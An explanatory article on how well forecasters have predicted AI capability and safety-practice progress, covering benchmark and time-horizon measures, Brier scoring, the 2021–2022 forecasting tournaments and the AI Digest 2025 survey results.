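# Forecasting how fast AI capabilities and safety practice improve under pressure

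## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasting AI progress means predicting what AI systems or their developers will do by a given date. Most published forecasts are about capabilities, such as the score a system will reach on a mathematics exam or the year in which AI will match human professionals. Far fewer are about safety practice, which consists of the testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and pauses a developer uses to prevent harm from its systems, and the rules that govern these measures. The developers are mostly a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. How risky their next systems will be depends on how fast both capabilities and safety practice improve, since a system that can help with a cyberattack is less dangerous if its safeguards work.

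Forecasts of how fast AI capabilities and safety practice improve are poor guides to each other. If the best AI system answers 40% of the questions on a test this year and 70% next year, capability on that test has risen by 30 points, and the record will not fall back to 40% the year after. Safety practice has no comparable scale, and it can get worse. A company can announce a practice, put it in place, weaken it or drop it, and outsiders often see only the announcement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Counting these documents doesn't show how many of the 12 companies ran the tests they described, or whether the updates tightened or loosened the rules.

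### Competitive and operational pressure

Competitive pressure is the push to move faster or promise less because rivals may get ahead. Some of the spending on AI data centres may come from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers, points out that a firm may invest without having concluded that transformative AI is close, because it did not want to risk coming second. The same pressure can hold back a safety practice, such as measuring how much of an AI company's own research AI systems now carry out. Sarma and colleagues treat that share as the most relevant early sign of rapid capability gains. AI companies are best placed to measure it, but a single company may be reluctant to collect or disclose the figure while its competitors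 do not. Competition can also improve safety practice along with capabilities. If a bank picks the supplier with the better security, the losing bidder has a commercial reason to improve its own.

Operational pressure is the push to change practice that comes from running AI systems, through incidents, attacks, failed tests and outside scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, so the public got more capable systems and safety practice also advanced. If the companies had held the models back, the same test results would have strengthened safety practice but delayed the public's access to the models.

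Both pressures work through adaptation, a change of behaviour in response to a problem, which alters the outcome the forecaster is trying to predict. Forecasters who foresee a danger but leave out the response to it tend to expect too much harm, an error Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. Forecasts can also cause adaptation. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growth of computer chips and became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

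### Three yardsticks for capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers or a scoring program, and a benchmark score is usually the share that a system gets right. Scores are easy to forecast and check, but benchmarks become less useful over time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, many leading models came to score in the high 80s, where a difference of a few points no longer shows which system is better. Forecasters call this saturation. Competitive pressure also affects scores. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to the LM Arena leaderboard that differed substantially from the public release. Test questions can also leak into training data. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time. A forecaster may therefore predict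 a score correctly but still be wrong about the system's ability.

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds; writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes; one job of speeding up a trading simulator takes eight hours. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

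p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the system can work alone. The two hours are the time the task would take a new hire or a freelancer with little background on the project. The figures are also rough. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction and found horizons 40 to 100 times lower on visual computer-use tasks. Some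 doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one score that combines its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150; there is no maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

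score = σ(α × (C − D))

The factor α differs between benchmarks, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Fitting this equation to 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks yields all the capabilities and difficulties at once, so an old model and a new one can be compared on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, but in the data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

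Safety practice has no measures like these, so a forecaster has to break it into questions with definite answers, such as whether a named company will publish a certain test result before a certain date.

### Stating a forecast so that it can fail

A point forecast is a single value, such as 55% for the best score on a test next June. Suppose five people forecast 45, 50, 55, 70 and 90%. The median forecast, the middle value when the forecasts are put in order, is 55%. The average is 62% because the highest forecast raises it, but the median would stay at 55% even if that forecast were 99%.

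A point forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so she can add a credible interval, a range that she believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose her 90% credible interval is 40 to 75%, with a 5% chance on either side, and the actual score is 72%, just inside the interval. If she put 93% of her probability on values below 72%, the outcome fell at the 93rd percentile of her forecast. One such outcome proves little, but over many questions, about one outcome in ten should land above her 90th percentile. If half of them do, her forecasts were too low.

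The number of questions can overstate the evidence about a forecaster's skill, because forecasts about AI in the same year tend to go wrong together. Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new high on their scale after September 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. A forecaster who missed that one change could have been wrong on a dozen benchmarks at once, and those misses should count as closer to one error than to twelve.

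Every question also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding which answer was right. These matter even when a computer produces the number, because the number can later be revised. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Suppose a question asks whether any model will pass ten hours, and the longest measured horizon is 11 hours. A 20% cut would lower it to 8.8 hours and change the answer from yes to no, even though the model is the same. The criteria should therefore name the version of the measure and the date of the reading. The same applies to the Epoch index, where new data can shift the scores of old models.

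Criteria for safety practice need even more care. The question "Will the company keep its promise to pause?" might be judged by the text of the company's policy or by its conduct, and the promise can go untested for years if no occasion for a pause arises.

### Scoring probabilities

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

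If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q equals p, so she expects to score best by stating what she believes, without exaggeration.

A single question is not enough to show who is the better forecaster. If the event had not happened, the 10% forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the 60% forecaster 0.36. The 60% forecast has the better expected score only if the event's real chance was above 35%, and nobody can determine that chance from one outcome. The Brier score is also of little use for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a negligible difference even though one forecaster thought the danger was three times as high.

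A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so about seven in ten of the events to which she gives 70% occur. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. If three in ten new models break a record, a person who answers 30% for every model is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which models are more likely to break it. The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who do well on short-term, precise questions, such as next year's score on a named test, may do badly on distant and vague ones, such as when human-level AI will arrive.

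### The two baselines

A score means little on its own, so every forecaster should be compared with two baselines that require no insight. "No change" predicts that next year's value will equal today's, and trend extrapolation continues a measured past rate of change. On yes-or-no questions, if a forecaster's Brier score averages 0.18 and the baseline's averages 0.24, her skill is 1 − 0.18/0.24 = 0.25, meaning her score is 25% lower, and therefore better, than the baseline's. Negative skill means the baseline scored better.

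Forecasts of quantities can be compared directly by how far they miss. On the raw scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year. A forecast for one year later would be 2.65 assuming no change and 3.20 assuming the trend continues. Suppose a forecaster says 2.90 and the true figure is 3.10. She misses by 0.20, which is better than the no-change forecast (0.45) but worse than the trend (0.10).

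A straight-line forecast depends on where the trend is taken to start. When Ho and colleagues let the slope change once, the break fell in April 2024, with a rate of about 0.35 a year before it and 0.69 after. Starting from 2.65, those rates give 3.00 or 3.34 after one year. The 95% interval for the slope of their single trend, 0.45 to 0.67 a year, excludes both rates because it allows for error in measuring the slope but not for a change in what drives it. The break is uncertain, since their method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The single trend still did fairly well in a hard case. Fitted in September 2024, just before the reasoning models appeared and at a date the researchers picked as the least favourable, it would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

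For safety practice, the "no change" forecast is simply that today's policy will still be in force next year. There is almost no data for extrapolating a trend. A forecast could instead use how often companies have kept, tightened or dropped a given kind of promise within a year, but the sample would be small because the earliest safety frameworks date from 2023 and only about a dozen companies have one. The cases also aren't independent, because rivals watch and copy one another.

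## The forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022

Enough time has passed for researchers to score two forecasting tournaments, one from 2021 and one from 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the first, in which participants predicted how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the second, which covered several subjects, including AI. Participants in both gave probabilities before anyone knew the answers and could earn money for accurate forecasts.

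### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

Steinhardt's research group opened the contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best benchmark scores any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave each answer as a probability distribution, so Steinhardt could check their credible intervals as well as their point forecasts. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates.

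The hardest of the four benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from contests for top US high-school mathematicians. According to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023), who reviewed both tournaments, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. The best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021. The benchmark's creators observed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the best model scored 44% in 2021, while experts in each subject scored about 90%.

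The other two benchmarks involved images. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short video clips. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The contest used an adversarial version, in which an attacker changes each photograph slightly to cause a mistake. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of photographs that the system still classifies correctly.

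| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, and the other two fell inside. If the forecasters had been calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The questions weren't fully independent, since MATH and MMLU both depend on language models, but a miss of 37.6 points on MATH is hard to attribute to bad luck. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH by June 2022. Their forecast for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high when he first saw it, but a model came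 within two points of that figure three years early.

The forecasters underestimated progress but still did better than the "no change" baseline. They missed by 38 points on MATH and 10 on MMLU, while the baseline missed by about 43 and 23. Extrapolating a trend would have been difficult on MATH because the benchmark was only months old and few models had been tested on it. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed in their first year. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That example would have justified a much wider interval for MATH, although the reader proposed it in hindsight.

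### The robustness result

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four measures related to safety, and the only one on which the forecasters overestimated progress. Steinhardt called this somewhat worrying, since it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compiled the arguments that teams made in the 2022 tournament. Their list includes the claim that AI safety was progressing more slowly than AI development, with a supporting note that links to Steinhardt's results.

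One benchmark isn't enough evidence for that claim. The outcome was 3.8 points below the forecast and inside the 90% interval. Outcomes fall below even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median about half the time, so a single modest shortfall needs no special explanation. The shortfall also measures progress relative to expectations, and a score can rise quickly and still miss a high forecast.

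The comparison also confounds safety with subject matter. The two large surprises came on tests of language and mathematics. Video recognition, which has no particular connection with safety, beat its forecast by only 2.3 points. A gap between language and images therefore explains the four results about as well as a gap between capability and safety does. Separating the two explanations would have required a safety benchmark for language models.

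Robust accuracy is also a property of an image classifier, and it is little evidence of a developer's safety practice. A developer could test a weak classifier thoroughly and refuse to sell it, or release a stronger one without any tests. The result does show that the same forecasters, in the same year, could be far too low on mathematics and slightly too high on a safety-related measure. A forecaster who responded to the mathematics error by raising all her forecasts would have made the error on robust accuracy worse.

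### Did the contest's design cause the misses?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had lacked the incentive, the tools or the skill to do better. The prize money was a small incentive, at about $20 per person per question when divided among the participants and the four dates. Hypermind's interface also sometimes limited how wide a distribution could be, which could make the credible intervals too narrow.

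Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record who had published his own predictions, later estimated how much this limit had mattered. He gave a 40% chance that without the limit, his interval for MMLU would have contained the outcome. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the outcome would still have been above his 95th percentile. The interface may therefore explain the miss on MMLU, but probably not the much larger one on MATH.

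A separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, helps to test all three explanations. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500, and the software it used allowed distributions of any shape. In its forecast of the best MATH score for 2026, 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile. These well-paid specialists thus saw only about a one-in-four chance of a higher record in 2026, but a model reached 50.3% in 2022.

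The best excuse for the low forecast on MATH is the timing of the record. Google published the record result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, and progress on MATH would have counted as slower than forecast. When a score moves in jumps, a point forecast for a given day can look far too low or slightly too high depending on a publication date.

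The forecasters' distributions are harder to excuse, because they gave almost no weight to a jump of this size in the first year. A distribution that allowed for one would have looked reasonable on either day. The coincidence also applied only to MATH.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. His suspicion can't be checked because the researchers had registered no predictions.

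### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU as of 30 June 2023, and he reports the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). MATH reached 69.6%, slightly lower than he expected (the 41st percentile of his distribution), and MMLU reached 86.4%, slightly higher than he expected (the 66th percentile). The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, did a little better than his.

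The Hypermind forecasters had seen the previous year's misses but still did badly on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt wrote at the time that this seemed too low, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The actual score, from OpenAI's GPT-4, was far outside their distribution. They did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the outcome.

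A person who took part in both tournaments thought Hypermind did poorly partly because its traders were less well informed, and said the site's display of the current score might also have pulled their forecasts down towards it. This participant had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did, so outside forecasters were partly predicting something that insiders had already measured.

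Steinhardt had also written down his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine. A version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics gained about 19. He roughly estimated that 11 points came from GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data than Minerva, and 8 from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracted 1 because it had seen less specialised mathematical text. Most of these factors were on his list, but he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects.

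The question's rules also helped Steinhardt's forecast. The same research included a method of choosing among the model's answers that raised its score by about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. If that result had counted, the record would have been near 80%, and Steinhardt would probably have underestimated progress on both benchmarks. Within weeks of the closing date, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH. Readers of his review disagreed about whether such a result should count, because the original questions' designers had assumed that systems would work without a calculator, but this wasn't clear from the Metaculus question.

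Steinhardt acknowledged that two forecasts are very little evidence of skill. He had also made them just after Minerva's result, when large gains were easier to believe in. His success at least shows that forecasters could avoid repeating the 2022 miss, though Hypermind's example shows that seeing one large error does not always prevent the next.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people who had proven accurate in earlier tournaments, and others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, where they exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. They wanted to find out whether people who disagreed about threats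 to humanity could persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary of the findings, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

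| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the olympiad question, the experts gave the outcome almost four times the superforecasters' probability, but their lead was smaller than that ratio suggests. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both close to the worst possible. The four errors are not fully independent, because advances in the same family of language models drove all four results.

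The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were lower still. In the opening stage, around July 2022, they put their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 at 55%, less than five points above the record that Minerva had just set. *AI forecasting two years in* attributes this to the superforecasters missing the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, after some participants had read about the Hypermind contest, but the new forecasts were still too low. One participant cited the contest's results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

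Forecasts sometimes fell after discussion. Cotra and Piper report that the experts and the superforecasters both ended the tournament expecting the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. They thought this was far too low and predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who went through the tournament's records found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. The question concerns 2030, so it has no final score yet.

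### Forecasts that were too optimistic

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, treats Steinhardt's contests as part of a pattern in which forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress". This fairly describes the results on language and mathematics, but it is too strong as a general rule about AI, or about technology as a whole.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were both much too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

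In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may have done better on AI because they knew the field, but mere optimism about their own technologies would have produced the same pattern. Four related AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

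Other evidence about AI forecasts is also mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a study from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined a separate set of questions on Metaculus. Overall, it found no evidence that the forecasts were biased towards progress that was too fast or too slow. But when forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to miss by a wide margin. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, although if the forecasts were calibrated, they would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

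Cotra and Piper describe similarly mixed results from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The researchers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but they overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated progress in language. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, the errors on language had grown. Researchers thought AI was years away from being able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do so a few months later.

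The choice of questions may partly explain why these results differ from those of the two tournaments. Steinhardt picked new, difficult benchmarks. A score of 7% can rise by 43 points but can fall by only 7, so surprises on such a benchmark will mostly be upward. The forecasters might have overestimated progress in a contest about the cost of domestic robots or the arrival of driverless taxis.

### Simple rules and medians

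The superforecasters scored lower on AI, but they were not less accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the 3rd percentile.

As individuals, however, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat two simple baselines, "no change" and trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Language model benchmarks were among the fastest-changing quantities in the tournament, so the overall result is a weak reason to assume "no change" about AI. On MATH, that assumption would have done worse in the first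 year than the Hypermind forecasters did.

The median of many forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of "no change" and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but on the AI benchmarks most participants erred in the same direction, which a median does little to correct. The institute has since set up regular panels on AI.

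### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The groups disagreed most about the distant future. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The correlations between accuracy on near-term questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute therefore could not use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, as it had hoped to do.

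The superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are hard to interpret, because people who underestimate the speed of AI progress do not necessarily underestimate its danger. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, supposing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do, and a better forecast of MATH scores would not have settled it.

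The tournament also used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts that nobody could check for decades. Participants predicted what the other participants would say, and those who came closest scored highest. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people) gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts (five people) gave 0.24%. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another's views more accurately, and they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring may therefore have measured familiarity with the group as much as insight into the future, so these low figures don't necessarily show that better forecasters worry less.

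Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants looked for support for their existing beliefs once the prospect of an embarrassing outcome became remote. In line with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

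Part of the dispute was about how safety practice would respond to operational and competitive pressure. According to Hadshar, some teams that argued for low risk expected people to see the danger and keep AI away from critical systems, while others expected regulation to work or safety research to keep growing. Teams on the other side argued that people would hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient, and that investment in safety would stay too low because no single actor had enough reason to pay for it. The tournament has yet to test these predictions, because its 38 scored questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress.

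## The yearly surveys of 2025 and 2026

Two newer projects help show whether forecasters learned from the earlier errors in predicting AI progress on language and mathematics. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, ran public surveys for 2025 and 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts since June 2025.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

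AI Digest asked people to predict where a set of measures would stand on 31 December 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most heard of it through AI Digest's posts on X, its mailing list or the organisers' contacts, so they did not represent the public or AI researchers. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience of AI. Four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

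Five questions were about benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests.
- OSWorld tests everyday computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document.
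- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

Other questions covered the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of three AI companies and the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
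| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Public concern about technology | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | −1.4 points |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on every measure except public concern. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low, but a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low.

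Some of this accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points below the final score, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10 points above it. These errors offset each other, so the combined median came within a point of the outcome.

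Two of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting figure and outcome come from substantially different tests.

### The revenue miss

Respondents expected fast progress in AI, but they still greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for it. One reason is that the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, in which OpenAI's part dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, a total of about $6.4 billion without xAI's small revenue. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion instead of $4.7 billion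 raises the forecast from $14.1 billion to $19.2 billion.

The median forecast implied growth by a factor of about 3.4. OpenAI's revenue had grown by about the same factor during 2024, from $1.6 billion to $5.5 billion, so the median was close to an extrapolation of that trend from the old figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from faster growth in 2025, when revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

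Some respondents may have predicted total revenue for the year instead of annualised revenue at its end, which would have made their answers too low. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations for this question. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly to full-year revenue, and the rest were too vague to classify. This confusion was probably a minor cause, especially since anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor would have reached an annualised number anyway.

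Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. About 110 to 150 people per question gave valid 80% credible intervals, which were optional. These intervals contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue.

### Cybench and the behaviour of developers

Epoch AI found two main causes of the Cybench miss in the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Some respondents said the tasks looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many others overestimated how reluctant developers would be to report high scores. They reasoned that reporting a high score on a hacking benchmark would invite scrutiny, because such a score suggests that the system could help with real attacks.

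The question therefore asked respondents to forecast both how good AI systems would become at hacking and what their developers would publish about it. A respondent could have been right about the systems' ability and still have missed because she was wrong about what developers would disclose. The developers may have been open partly because of competitive pressure, since publishing a high score also advertises a model's ability.

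Outsiders can test models too, so silence from developers would not have settled the matter either. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45% on Cybench. AI Digest did not know this while the survey was running and told respondents that the best score was 35%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, the median forecast would have been 72% and its error half as large.

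Sleepwalk bias would have led respondents to underestimate the reaction to a danger, but on Cybench they overestimated how cautious developers would be. They also expected public concern about technology to more than quadruple, partly because some thought job losses and worries about AI safety would draw attention, but it rose by only about half. Two questions can't establish a general bias in the opposite direction, and hiding a test score would not have made anyone safer. But the results show that forecasters can go wrong by assuming a strong reaction as well as by assuming none.

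### The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that its tasks suited reasoning models and that developers worked hard to raise their scores on it. Some also noted that the best score was already about 72% and that scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly from that level. The 72% was OpenAI's result for o3, which had five attempts at each problem. AI Digest counted only single-attempt results, the best of which was 62% at the end of 2024, so respondents who started from 72% began about ten points too high.

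Faulty problems may also have limited the final score. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier studies had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 weakens this argument. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's later page on the benchmark and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

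That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A system that solved only the other problems would score about 84%. To reach the median forecast of 88%, it would also have to pass about 22 of the 82, whose tests reject correct solutions.

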